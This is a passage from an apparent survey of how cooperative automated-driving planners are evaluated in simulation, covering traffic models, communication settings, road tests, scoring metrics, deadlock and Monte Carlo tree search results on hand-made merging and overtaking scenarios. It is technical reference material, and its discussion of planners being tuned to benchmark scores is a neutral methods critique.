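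The model also ignores cars in neighbouring lanes. nuPlan, a benchmark described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), is built from recorded driving. Its IDM cars start with their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane. They never open a gap for a car waiting to merge, so a planner succeeds by forcing its way in rather than waiting for help.

### Learned driver models

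Learned models use recordings to predict how drivers will move, given the vehicles around them. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by SMART, a learned model that predicts each car's movement half a second at a time. Over eight seconds, the SMART cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for the IDM cars.

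Hagedorn and colleagues tested planners on 30 lane changes, ten at each of three traffic densities. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. In the densest traffic, a learned planner called PlanTF came first with 74 points when the IDM controlled the other cars, but scored only 42 when SMART controlled them. A planner that only uses the IDM to follow the car ahead came first in the SMART traffic, with 53 points. Many of these lane changes were close to impossible, and the researchers note that rule-based planners tended to fail gracefully, for example by not attempting the change. With only ten scenarios per density, a few failures can also change a score substantially.

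Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, made a similar comparison with a different learned model. Both groups used Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, so their results can be set side by side:

| What drives the tested car | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic (Hagedorn) | IDM traffic (Peng) | Learned traffic (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
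| IDM (rule-based) | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| The recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two groups' scores differ by about a point at most with IDM traffic, but the groups disagree about which planner is better when the traffic is learned. PDM-Closed scores 11 points higher than Diffusion Planner in SMART traffic and 8 or 9 points lower in Peng and colleagues' learned traffic.

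The last row suggests a reason. The recorded human path scores much higher in Peng and colleagues' traffic, probably because that traffic stays closer to the recording. They let only the cars that interact most with the tested car react, and replay the rest. This would favour planners that learned to imitate recorded drivers, as Diffusion Planner and PlanTF did. A suite should therefore name the exact traffic model and version, because "learned traffic" doesn't describe a test fully enough.

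The traffic model's settings also matter. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulation system with adjustable learned traffic, reports that the tested car's collision rate in scenes with dense interaction was 3.8% with the default setting, 2.1% with the most conservative one and 15.6% with the most aggressive one.

### Copies of the planner

When every vehicle runs the same planner, the other vehicles can plan ahead and make room for the tested car. Naumann and colleagues had two cars approach a narrowing from opposite ends, each running a copy of a cooperative planner. Each copy looked for the best joint solution for both cars, and both chose the same car to go first without exchanging messages. Agreement was easier because both copies applied the same cost function to the same exact positions.

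Such agreement may rest on a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention, such as driving on the right, as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it. Suppose planner P always lets the car going uphill through a narrowing first, and planner Q the car going downhill. Two copies of the same planner always agree on who goes first. But if P drives uphill and Q downhill, both enter the narrowing, and if they swap directions, both wait forever.

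*ConventionPlay* detects this with a cross-play matrix, in which X_ij is the score when planner i meets planner j. A suite that tests each planner only with copies of itself fills in only the diagonal. For P and Q, the diagonal would show perfect success and the other two entries complete failure.

Planners trained through self-play, in which they drive among copies of themselves, are especially prone to this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes behaviour learned through self-play as brittle with people who follow other conventions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their self-play planners had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Copies of the same planner may cope when a car fails to stop, but a driver who expects it to stop may not.

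A small amount of human driving data can make cars trained by self-play less aggressive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained by self-play alone sometimes drove aggressively through narrow gaps. After 30 minutes of recorded human driving was added to about 60 years of simulated experience, the cars waited for others to pass. They also coordinated better with simulated stand-ins for human drivers, although this was not a test with people.

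### People at the controls

Naumann and colleagues' simulator also lets a person drive one of the cars with a steering wheel. This tests most directly whether people understand a planner's intentions, but it is hard to repeat because people differ, and someone who drives the same merge ten times learns what the planner will do. If everyone meets planner P before planner Q, Q may score better only because the drivers have practised, so the order should vary between drivers. People may also accept gaps in a simulator that they would refuse on the road, where a mistake could injure them.

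The planner must also run in real time. Naumann and colleagues slowed their simulation down because their prototype planner was too slow, but that isn't possible when a person is driving.

### The CAV share as a test variable

Most suites with mixed traffic combine planner-controlled CAVs with simulated human drivers. Two vehicles can make an agreement only if both are CAVs, so the CAV share determines how often this is possible. If four of ten vehicles are CAVs, a share of 40%, only 6 of the 45 possible pairs (13%) consist of two CAVs. The benefit of cooperation can therefore be small at low shares and grow quickly as the share rises.

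Changing the share of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) also changes how the traffic behaves, because a CAV's software accelerates and accepts gaps differently from a human-driver model. A cooperative planner should therefore be compared with a baseline in which the same CAVs drive without cooperating. The suite should also record which vehicles are CAVs, since a CAV at the front of a queue can influence the queue more than one at the back.

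*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (Mertens and Buchholz, 2025) tested a central planner that runs on a roadside server and sends each connected automated vehicle (CAV) the times at which it may enter or must leave a shared conflict zone. The tests used 316 scenarios at 13 real locations: five intersections, seven roundabouts and a road narrowing. Each scenario ran for 60 seconds with every combination of five methods and eleven CAV shares, for a total of about 290 hours of simulated traffic.

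Each scenario contained at most ten vehicles. To keep the traffic dense, the simulator returned vehicles that left the scene to the start of their lane. A learned model controlled the human-driven cars. The planner used a separate, smaller model to predict them, so its predictions could be wrong, as they could be on a real road. In tests on recorded traffic, this smaller model predicted the right crossing order in 84% of intersection scenes and 78% of roundabout scenes.

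Two of the five methods don't plan manoeuvres. In the first, CAVs don't cooperate at all, and in the second, the server only sends each CAV information about which other CAVs won't cross its path. The other three set the order of the CAVs by arrival, by an urgency value from a small neural network, or through a search that compares up to 100 possible sets of priorities.

| Method | Average wait, 40% CAVs | Average wait, 100% CAVs | Vehicles per hour, 100% CAVs | Vehicles that stop, 100% CAVs |
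|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 4.6 s | 5.1 s | 1,166 | 30% |
| Route information only | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | +7% | 24% |
| Order of arrival | 4.1 s | 2.4 s | +18% | 20% |
| Urgency | 4.0 s | 2.2 s | +18% | 23% |
| Search | 4.0 s | 1.8 s | +19% | 26% |

When 40% of vehicles are CAVs, the search cuts waiting time by 13%, and route information alone achieves more than half of that reduction. The three ordering methods perform almost equally at this share, so a suite that tested only this share could hardly rank them. At 100%, the search gives a waiting time a quarter lower than the order of arrival does, but it causes more stops. Without cooperation, vehicles wait longer at 100% CAVs than at 40% (first row), so the baseline has to change with the share.

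The results for the narrowing come from only six scenarios. One direction has priority at the narrowing, and an unbroken stream from that side gives the highest possible throughput. The urgency and search methods alternated between the two sides, which cut the average wait by about 10% but let fewer vehicles through and caused more stops. At roundabouts, cooperation raised throughput by up to 30%.

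About 1.1% of the runs ended in a software crash or a timeout, mostly for reasons unrelated to manoeuvre planning, and Mertens and Buchholz excluded those scenarios from all evaluations. The exclusions are too few to explain a halved waiting time, but they could affect the safety results, which depend on rare events. At these two CAV shares, a second vehicle entered a conflict zone less than a second after the first had left it in at most 0.4% of encounters.

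### What to specify about communication

A suite with messages has to state what they contain, how far they reach, how long they take and how many get lost.

Mertens and Buchholz's test shows that adding one item of data, route information, can change the results. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which vehicles broadcast their position, speed and size, a goal point on their route, and whether they accept instructions. A roadside unit replies with a list of detected objects and a path for each automated vehicle. A suite also has to state whether such data are exact or contain measurement errors.

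In the on-ramp merge, B needs about 125 metres to make room for A with mild braking. If messages reach only 100 metres, B receives A's request too late to brake mildly and still make room, however good the planner is.

Mizdrak and colleagues measured the delay between a vehicle sending its state and receiving a path based on it. The median was 49 milliseconds and the maximum 69, so at 50 km/h the vehicle had typically moved 0.7 metres before the path arrived. The delay seemed to grow with more messages on the channel, so a value measured with two vehicles may be too low for twenty. Delays can be far longer if a language model writes the messages, as in CoLMDriver, which was tested on InterDrive.

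The lane-change protocol described earlier lets a vehicle try a request about five times before giving up. If each request and each answer has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, all five attempts fail about 0.02% of the time. With a 50% chance of loss, they all fail about 24% of the time. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance while a truck blocks the signal, and one burst can make all five attempts fail. A suite should therefore specify how losses cluster as well as their average rate.

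Naumann and colleagues' simulator can set message delay and loss separately for each vehicle, and it attaches the sender's position to every message so that users can model the effects of distance. The suite should also define what a vehicle does when a message doesn't arrive. Mizdrak and colleagues' vehicles, for example, always keep a backup path of their own.

### Checking simulated results on public roads

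In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) tested two planners in simulation and then at the same T-junction in Ulm, Germany. One searches for the best set of priorities, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Both run on a roadside server.

Klimke and colleagues simulated 480 scenarios with up to eight vehicles. They ran each scenario once with CAVs only and once with half the vehicles human-driven, using a learned model to simulate the human drivers. They excluded 5 scenarios from the CAV-only runs and 14 from the mixed runs because other software crashed or timed out. The simulation included the planners' computing time but no message delay.

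When all vehicles were CAVs, both planners removed most of the stops on the side road, but some main-road vehicles took slightly longer. In mixed traffic, the planners found a cooperative manoeuvre in only about a third of the scenarios, and the gains were smaller. The search-based planner saved more time than the learned one but left smaller safety margins. With CAVs only, 35% of its scenarios included two vehicles passing through a conflict zone less than a second apart, compared with 7% for the learned planner and 4% without cooperation.

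On the road, three automated cars approached the junction from its three arms in normal traffic. One came along the main road with priority, one was turning left off the main road, and one was turning right out of the side road. Klimke and colleagues made 5 runs under the normal priority rules, 12 with the search-based planner and 20 with the learned one. The 5G network added about 15 milliseconds of delay.

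With either planner, the two turning cars each saved roughly 7 seconds, and the car that gave up its priority rarely lost more than 2 seconds. The three cars' average speed rose from below 5 m/s to about 7.5 m/s.

In the road runs, as in the simulation, one car gave up a little time and others gained much more. The runs don't confirm the size of this effect, because they covered one arrangement of three cars that suits cooperation, while the simulation covered hundreds of arrangements. They also don't confirm the search-based planner's advantage, since both planners saved about the same time on the road. Klimke and colleagues did not compare safety margins in the road runs, because the three cars used different motion-planning software that they had not fully tuned to meet the assigned times. They also did not check whether the simulated human drivers behaved like the real ones at the junction,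 so the road runs are better evidence for the planners than for the simulated background traffic.

Mizdrak and colleagues also went from simulation to a public road, at an intersection with traffic lights in Braunschweig, where their roadside system prescribed the paths of two automated cars. The strongest braking was similarly gentle in both, at 1.2 m/s² in a simulated left turn and 1.4 m/s² in a real right turn, but the simulation had four automated vehicles on conflicting paths. The road test shows that real cars can follow such paths comfortably. It doesn't show how much time the system saves, because it included no comparison without cooperation.

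## Scoring a run

After a run, the suite's software computes a few numbers from every vehicle's recorded movements. Each number describes only one aspect of the drive.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Runs with a collision / all runs | % | Near misses and the force of the impact |
| Time to collision | Distance / closing speed | s | Close passes on crossing paths |
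| Route completion, R | 100 · distance covered / route length | % | How safely the vehicle drove |
| Infraction score, P | Product of a penalty factor for each infraction | 0 to 1 | Failure to make progress |
| Driving score | R · P | 0 to 100 | Whether the loss came from stopping or colliding |
| Success rate | Successful runs / all runs | % | How badly the other runs failed |
| Delay | Travel time − travel time on an empty road | s | Vehicles that never arrive |
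| Deviation from desired speed | Difference between actual and desired speed, added up over time | m | Whether the vehicle had a good reason to slow down |
| Acceleration and jerk | a = dv/dt and j = da/dt | m/s², m/s³ | Hard braking forced on other vehicles |
| Throughput | Vehicles that pass a point / time | vehicles per hour | Long waits for a few vehicles |
| Planning time | Computing time per decision | ms | Whether the decision was any good |

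### Measuring safety, progress and comfort

A collision rate depends on whether it is calculated per run or per vehicle. If two cars collide in 10 of 100 runs, and each run has eight vehicles, the rate is 10% per run but 2.5% per vehicle.

The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to collision as the shortest time until two vehicles' predicted positions meet, or infinity if they never do. The formula in the table holds for cars in one lane at constant speed. The measure is much less reliable at intersections. If one car enters the crossing area half a second after another leaves it, both at constant speed, their predicted positions never meet and the value stays infinite. Post-encroachment time covers this case by measuring the time between one vehicle leaving the contested area and the next entering it, here 0.5 seconds.

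One way to get a single value per run is to take the shortest time to collision between any two vehicles, but this doesn't measure how long the danger lasted. Another is to add up the time spent below a threshold such as 3 seconds. If one car closes in for half a second and another tailgates for five seconds, both may reach a minimum of 2 seconds, but the tailgating car spends ten times as long below the threshold.

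Progress measures involve similar choices. A car that drives 2 m/s too slowly for 10 seconds and one that drives 10 m/s too slowly for 2 seconds both deviate by 20 metres, but if the speed differences are squared, the second car's deviation is five times as large. Throughput is useful in continuous traffic but means little with four cars, where it only reflects when the last one got through.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes with one situation each, compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. Its comfort measure is the share of path segments that stay within limits for acceleration, jerk and turning motion, according to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Both measures describe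 only the tested car, so they don't show when a merge that is smooth for that car is very uncomfortable for the driver behind.

Planning time affects a score only if the simulated traffic keeps moving while the planner computes. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres during 200 milliseconds of planning. In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues tested their language-model planner on merging scenarios with and without its computing time, and including that time lowered the driving score by 6.6%. The average planning time can hide rare long delays, so it helps to report the slowest 1% of decisions separately. Suites that include messaging may also measure the amount of data sent, as *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* does.

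### Four runs with the same average

Suppose planner A scores 100, 100, 40 and 0 in four runs, and planner B scores 60 each time. Both have an average driving score of 60. If success requires a full score, as in InterDrive, A succeeds in half its runs and B in none.

The kind of run that scores 60 depends on the penalty factors. CARLA's leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, has used two sets. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction has a coefficient c, and the infraction score is

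P = 1 / (1 + Σ c)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Full route with one infraction, 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Full route with one infraction, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 80 | 0.25 | 80.0 |

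Under the 2.0 rules, a car scores exactly 60 if it finishes its route after hitting one vehicle, or if it drives 60% of the route without an infraction and then stops for good. Planner B may therefore have caused four collisions or none, and only the separate route completion and infraction scores show which. Planner A's zero is easier to interpret, because under these rules a car that never drives off-road scores 0 only if it covers none of its route.

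If each of B's runs ended with one vehicle collision, the 2.1 rules would lower B's average to 58.8. A would then be ahead if its 40 came from a clean run that stopped early. Other suites are much stricter. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) multiplies the score by 0.2 for a vehicle collision, which would leave B with 20 at most. These factors are judgements about how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished trip.

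Benchmarks also define success differently. Bench2Drive requires the car to arrive in time without breaking a traffic rule. InterDrive's infraction score drops when cars collide, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything could still succeed. The MDrive challenge of Coscoy and colleagues requires a safe arrival within the time limit.

Driving score and success rate can also rank systems differently in published comparisons. In *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests four systems at simulated roadworks, one system has the highest driving score and another the highest success rate. A system's driving score also depends on how the scoring rules treat slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under rules that penalise slow driving and 73.9 under rules that report speed separately and allow more time.

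The average driving score in a published table is not the average completion multiplied by the average infraction score. Suppose one car collides with a vehicle but finishes, and another never moves. Under the 2.0 rules they score 60 and 0, an average of 30. Multiplying their average completion of 50% by their average infraction score of 0.8 would give 40.

### Deadlock

Safety figures mean little without route completion, because a planner that never moves has no collisions, no jerk and a perfect infraction score of 1. It also avoids CARLA's penalty for slow driving, which applies only when the car completes each quarter of its route.

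Liu and colleagues saw this problem when they tested parts of CoLMDriver separately. In one version, vehicles negotiated without first grouping those in conflict, and they kept stopping. The infraction score was 0.935, higher than the complete system's, but the vehicles covered only 10% of their routes and no run succeeded.

The driving score catches an early deadlock because the cars complete little of their routes, but it handles a late one badly. If two cars block each other at a narrowing 80% of the way along their routes, they score 80. If they collided there and then finished, they would score about 60. Under either set of CARLA rules, a deadlock after roughly 60% of the route scores higher than a finished route with one vehicle collision, so the ranking depends on the narrowing's position. Counting deadlocks separately avoids this but requires a definition, for example two or more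 vehicles standing still for 30 seconds because each is waiting for another, which excludes a queue at a red light.

Deadlocked runs also have to stay in the results, because dropping every run that reached the time limit would remove the failures that a cooperative suite should find. *WZPlanner* counts a run that ends because the car is blocked, and repeats a run only if the simulator fails.

Stopping can also be the right decision, yet score lower than a collision. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving systems as they approached two parked cars that left a gap of varying width. Three systems stopped in all 12 runs at the four narrowest widths, where the gap was too small to pass safely, and averaged between 37.8 and 40.6 points. A fourth, SimLingo, hit the parked cars in every one of these runs and averaged 52.2. Another system that pushed through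 averaged 36.1, slightly less than the three that stopped.

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy:

DA = ½ · (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it isn't)

A planner that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always goes gets at most 0.5. Across the scenarios, a rule-based expert reached 0.74 and the best learned system reached 0.60. However, the expert had the lowest average driving score of the seven planners in the parked-car test.

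The measure needs a correct answer for every scenario. Bulat and colleagues can determine the correct answer for oncoming traffic by measuring the gaps between cars, and they exclude doubtful gaps. In the two-car bottleneck described earlier, either car could reasonably go first at some speeds, so a suite would have to accept any order that gets both cars through.

### From several vehicles to one score

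A suite that tests several vehicles at once needs a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can decide which behaviour ranks first. In an invented example, car A merges from a ramp while cars B, C and D drive in the main lane. Each car starts with 100 points and loses 5 for every second of delay.

| What happens | Delay of A, B, C, D | Scores | Sum | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
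| A waits for a free gap | 6, 0, 0, 0 s | 70, 100, 100, 100 | 370 | 92.5 | 70 |
| A forces its way in | 0, 4, 3, 2 s | 100, 80, 85, 90 | 355 | 88.8 | 80 |
| B opens a gap for A | 1, 2, 1, 0 s | 95, 90, 95, 100 | 380 | 95.0 | 90 |

When A forces its way in instead of waiting, its own score rises from 70 to 100, but the group's mean falls from 92.5 to 88.8. Forcing in would rank first of the three outcomes in a suite that scores only A, and last in one that uses the mean. If runs are ranked by their lowest-scoring vehicle, forcing in ranks above waiting, because no car loses as much as A does when it waits. If the only requirement is that all four cars arrive, the three outcomes score the same.

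Within one scenario, summing and averaging the vehicles' scores rank planners in the same order. Across a suite, summing gives a scenario with eight cars four times the weight of one with two. InterDrive instead measures the total distance the vehicles cover as a percentage of their total planned distance. If one car finishes a 300-metre route and another never starts its 100-metre route, completion is 75%, even though only half the cars finished.

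### Scoring the group or the individual

The main argument for a group score is that cooperation usually leaves the helper worse off. B loses 10 points by opening the gap, so a planner scored only on B's drive learns to close it. Penalties for slow driving make this worse. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges another weakness of individual scoring, that nuPlan's measures reward conservative driving. A car that waits at the end of every ramp may score well on them while the traffic behind it stops. Liu and colleagues accordingly define the aim of cooperative driving as maximizing the total performance of all vehicles.

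One argument for individual scores is that few people would want a car that regularly makes them late for the benefit of strangers. A high group mean can hide one car's low score. For example, scores of 100, 100, 100 and 40 have a higher mean than four scores of 84. In mixed traffic, a group score also depends on drivers the planner doesn't control.

The scoring method should depend mostly on how many vehicles the planner controls. If it controls all of them, the group's result is due to the planner, and the mean is a sensible main score as long as the worst vehicle's score is reported with it. If it controls one car among human drivers, it is fairer to score that car and report separately how much delay it causes or saves the others, compared with a standard driver model in its place. Knies and Diermeyer's selection rule suggests a limit on sacrifice that would work in either case: the others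 must gain at least twice what the helping vehicle loses.

### Rating cooperative behaviour

Burger and colleagues distinguish three manoeuvre levels. At the lower two, cooperative planning and negotiated cooperation, a vehicle may still weight its own utility more heavily than that of others. It has to accept the best joint solution only at the highest level, collaboration.

These levels describe what a vehicle can do. To judge what it did in a particular run, an author can compare its behaviour with a reference behaviour, a method Burger and colleagues adapt from Düring and Pascheka. In the invented merge, B's reference behaviour is to hold its speed while A waits, for a total of 370 points. When B knowingly opens a gap, its own score falls by 10 and the total rises to 380, so the action is cooperative. If B had slowed down for some other reason, A would benefit just as much, but it wouldn't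 count as cooperation. The author can't distinguish these cases using only a recording of the cars' movements, and also needs the planner's internal record of why B slowed.

Vehicles that negotiate have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Suppose B reports that it would lose 25 points by opening the gap, instead of 10. The total for that option then appears to be 365, and the group chooses to let A wait. Burger and colleagues note that cooperation at the two higher levels therefore needs some mechanism for trust. They also leave the exact utility function to later work, so two authors applying the scheme to the same run could disagree about whether a vehicle cooperated.

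### Weighted cost functions

Search-based planners usually compare possible paths by cost, and a suite can score them the same way. The weighted sum that Althoff and colleagues use in CommonRoad has the form

J = Σ w_i · J_i

The terms include travel time, J_T = t_f, and integrals over the run, such as J_A = ∫ a² dt for acceleration, J_J = ∫ (da/dt)² dt for jerk and J_V = ∫ (v_des − v)² dt for deviation from the desired speed. A path that hits something isn't a valid solution, so low values on the other terms can't make up for a collision. NAVSIM handles this by multiplying penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, as *Perception in Plan* (2025) describes.

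The weights have a large effect on what counts as good driving. Two of the cost functions that Althoff and colleagues list are WX1, which weights speed deviation at 1 and acceleration at 0.1, and SM1, which weights them at 20 and 50. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, wants to reach 15 m/s and accelerates at a constant rate a. Counting only these two terms, its cost is

J = 5 · w_A · a + 41.7 · w_V / a

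With WX1's weights, the cost is lowest at a = 9.1 m/s², more than most cars can manage, while with SM1's it is lowest at 1.8 m/s². The other terms, such as WX1's penalty for jerk, would change these values, but the two functions favor different driving.

### Planning for the score

A planner that minimises the scoring function itself has an advantage over one that minimises anything else, even if both search equally well. In the acceleration example, a planner built for SM1 would incur 2.6 times the lowest possible cost when scored with WX1, and so would a planner built for WX1 when scored with SM1, even though each minimises the function it was built for. A comparison under a single cost function therefore partly measures how closely each planner's objective matches the one the suite's author chose.

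The 2023 nuPlan challenge may show a milder form of this. An early version of PDM-Hybrid came first among 25 teams. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains that the planner simulates its own candidate paths and scores the outcomes before choosing one. The closer this internal score is to the official one, the more it helps. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that a related planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 on nuPlan's common scenarios but 42 on a set of rarer ones. It succeeded in only one of ten scenarios that required it to pass a parked car, the one without oncoming traffic. The rarer scenarios are also harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the planner was fitted to the score.

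The CARLA leaderboard changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because participants had found that they could score higher by ending a run early than by trying to finish. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in each fifth of its route. Under the old 2.0 rules, it scores 40 · 0.6² = 14.4 if it stops after two fifths, but only 100 · 0.6⁵ = 7.8 if it finishes. Under the new 2.1 rules, it scores 16.7 if it stops there and 22.2 if it finishes.

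The new formula works when infractions are spread along a route, but cooperative scenarios are often short and have one conflict. If a planner has already covered more than 59% of the route and predicts a collision at that conflict, it still scores higher by stopping just before the conflict than by continuing.

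## Comparing search-based planners on small hand-made suites

A search-based planner looks through many possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the best score. It needs no training data, so researchers can test it on a few scenarios they have written themselves. Researchers in Karlsruhe, Germany, used such suites in two bodies of work. In one, they compared four algorithms. In the other, they spent years improving a single planner on the same fifteen scenarios.

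### Four algorithms for avoiding a collision

Frese and Beyerer (2011), in *A comparison of motion planning algorithms for cooperative collision avoidance*, compared the success rates and computing times of four algorithms in simulation. Frese (2012), in *Planung kooperativer Fahrmanöver für kognitive Automobile*, gives a detailed comparison of the same four kinds of algorithm:

- Tree search gives each car a few possible actions at three or four points in time and looks for the best combination. It first works out the lowest cost each car could achieve alone, which lets it skip combinations that can't be the best.
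- The elastic band method treats each car's path as a chain of points. Simulated forces keep the chain smooth and push it away from obstacles, road edges and other cars until the forces balance.
- Mixed-integer linear programming describes the problem with linear equations and inequalities. Yes-or-no variables determine on which side one car passes another.
- Priority-based planning handles the cars one after another. Each car avoids those planned before it and ignores the rest.

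Frese used 16 scenarios with two to six cars: two with oncoming traffic, four with an obstacle, five with overtaking and five at intersections. In each one, the simulated cars drove towards a collision, and Frese saved their states at regular intervals, which gave 20 to 151 starting states per scenario. The early states need no action, later ones need increasingly hard braking or swerving, and in most scenarios the collision is unavoidable from the last ones. A planner that solves more states can therefore often act later and still prevent the collision.

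A plan counted as correct if it avoided collisions, kept all cars on the road and stayed within their physical limits. The simulator didn't carry out the plans, so the test measures whether a planner finds a valid plan, not how well it drives.

| Algorithm | Strengths | Weaknesses | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Good success rate overall | Few decision points, so some finely timed manoeuvres are out of reach | Close to real time with up to four cars |
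| Elastic bands | Among the best in many scenarios | Depends on the initial path; struggles in tight spaces | Close to real time even with six cars |
| Mixed-integer programming | Among the best in overtaking | Simplified geometry, which hurts in slow turns | From a tenth of a second to hours |
| Priority-based planning | Swerving around a stationary obstacle | Oncoming cars that must both swerve | Not assessed |

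No algorithm was best in every scenario, and the ranking changed even between similar scenarios. Elastic bands came first in two of the five overtaking scenarios but were clearly behind in the other three. At one intersection, mixed-integer programming took about 0.1 seconds with two cars and 1 second with three, but with four it often failed to finish within an hour.

Priority-based planning did worst when two cars met head-on and both had to move aside, because the first car planned as if the second weren't there. Frese tried every order of the cars, up to 720 for six cars, and the best order usually did much better than a random one. The priority-based planner also had eight decision points, compared with three or four for tree search, because planning for one car at a time takes less computation. When limited to as few decision points as tree search, it did considerably worse in overtaking.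 Because the planners' settings differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning jointly.

Frese didn't know which starting states had a solution, so he divided each algorithm's successes by the number of states that at least one algorithm had solved. The percentages therefore depend on which algorithms are compared. For example, if a planner solves 18 of the 20 states that at least one algorithm solved, it scores 90%. If someone adds an algorithm that solves five other states, the first planner's score falls to 72%.

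### The scenarios SC01 to SC15

*Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics* (Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner, 2020) uses fifteen scenarios, eight of them adapted from Ulbrich and colleagues. *Implicit Cooperative Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Kurzer, 2023) describes all fifteen. The easiest have two vehicles and no obstacles, and the hardest has eight vehicles and many obstacles.

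| Scenario | Situation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| SC01 | Delay a merge because a car is approaching in the target lane | At least 2 |
| SC02 | React to a car approaching from behind | At least 2 |
| SC03 | Merge into moving traffic | At least 2 |
| SC04 | Adjust speed, then merge into moving traffic | At least 2 |
| SC05 | Change lanes so that another car can merge | At least 2 |
| SC06 | Delay a lane change until another car has merged | At least 2 |
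| SC07 | One car merges, past five parked cars | 3 |
| SC08 | One car merges | 5 |
| SC09 | Two cars merge | 5 |
| SC10 | Merge into the middle of three lanes | At least 2 |
| SC11 | Overtake with oncoming traffic | At least 2 |
| SC12 | Drive through a narrow passage with oncoming traffic | At least 2 |
| SC13 | The same, with a gap partway through the passage | At least 2 |
| SC14 | Find a way through a maze of obstacles on three lanes | 4 |
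| SC15 | The same kind of maze with more cars | 8 |

Kurzer prints the full file for SC07, a small but demanding scenario. Three cars drive at 8 m/s on a two-lane road, and each car's goal is to keep its lane and speed. Five parked cars block one lane, starting 29 metres ahead of the car in that lane. That car would reach them in about 3 seconds, and it is almost level with the front car in the free lane. The gap between the two cars in the free lane is 4.2 metres and the merging car is 4.7 metres long, so it must merge ahead of both, behind both, or between them after they make room. Starting positions vary randomly between runs, typically by about a metre along the road and 0.2 metres across it.

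### How Monte Carlo tree search plans for several vehicles

The planner builds a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions, where an action is a change in a car's speed and sideways position. Each iteration has four phases. The planner follows promising actions down the tree, adds an untried action, simulates random actions up to the end of the planning horizon, and uses the resulting reward to update the average value of every action along the way. To decide which action a to follow from scene s, it calculates

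UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the action's average reward so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the scene, N(s, a) is how often the planner has tried the action there, and c sets how much it favours rarely tried actions. With several cars, the planner keeps a separate list of values for each car, and all the cars choose at the same time. Eight cars with ten actions each then need 80 values instead of one for each of 100 million combinations. The cars still influence one another, because each action's reward depends on what the others did in the same simulation. Rewards also include the other cars' results, so slowing down for someone else can be a car's best action.

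In 2018, Kurzer and colleagues introduced the version for continuous actions, which can choose any speed change or sideways shift within a range. It cannot try all of the infinitely many possible actions, so it adds new ones gradually as it visits a scene more often.

### The baseline's results

Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner ran this planner 100 times for each combination of scenario and search length. The table gives the share of runs without a collision, which they call the success rate.

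| Scenario | 100 iterations | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC01 | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SC02 | 49% | 41% | 64% | 76% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| SC03 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SC04 | 89% | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| SC05 | 82% | 86% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| SC06 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
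| SC07 | 18% | 31% | 37% | 60% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| SC08 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| SC09 | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SC10 | 34% | 44% | 68% | 70% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| SC11 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 49% | 62% | 70% |
| SC12 | 2% | 4% | 16% | 26% | 62% | 95% | 97% |
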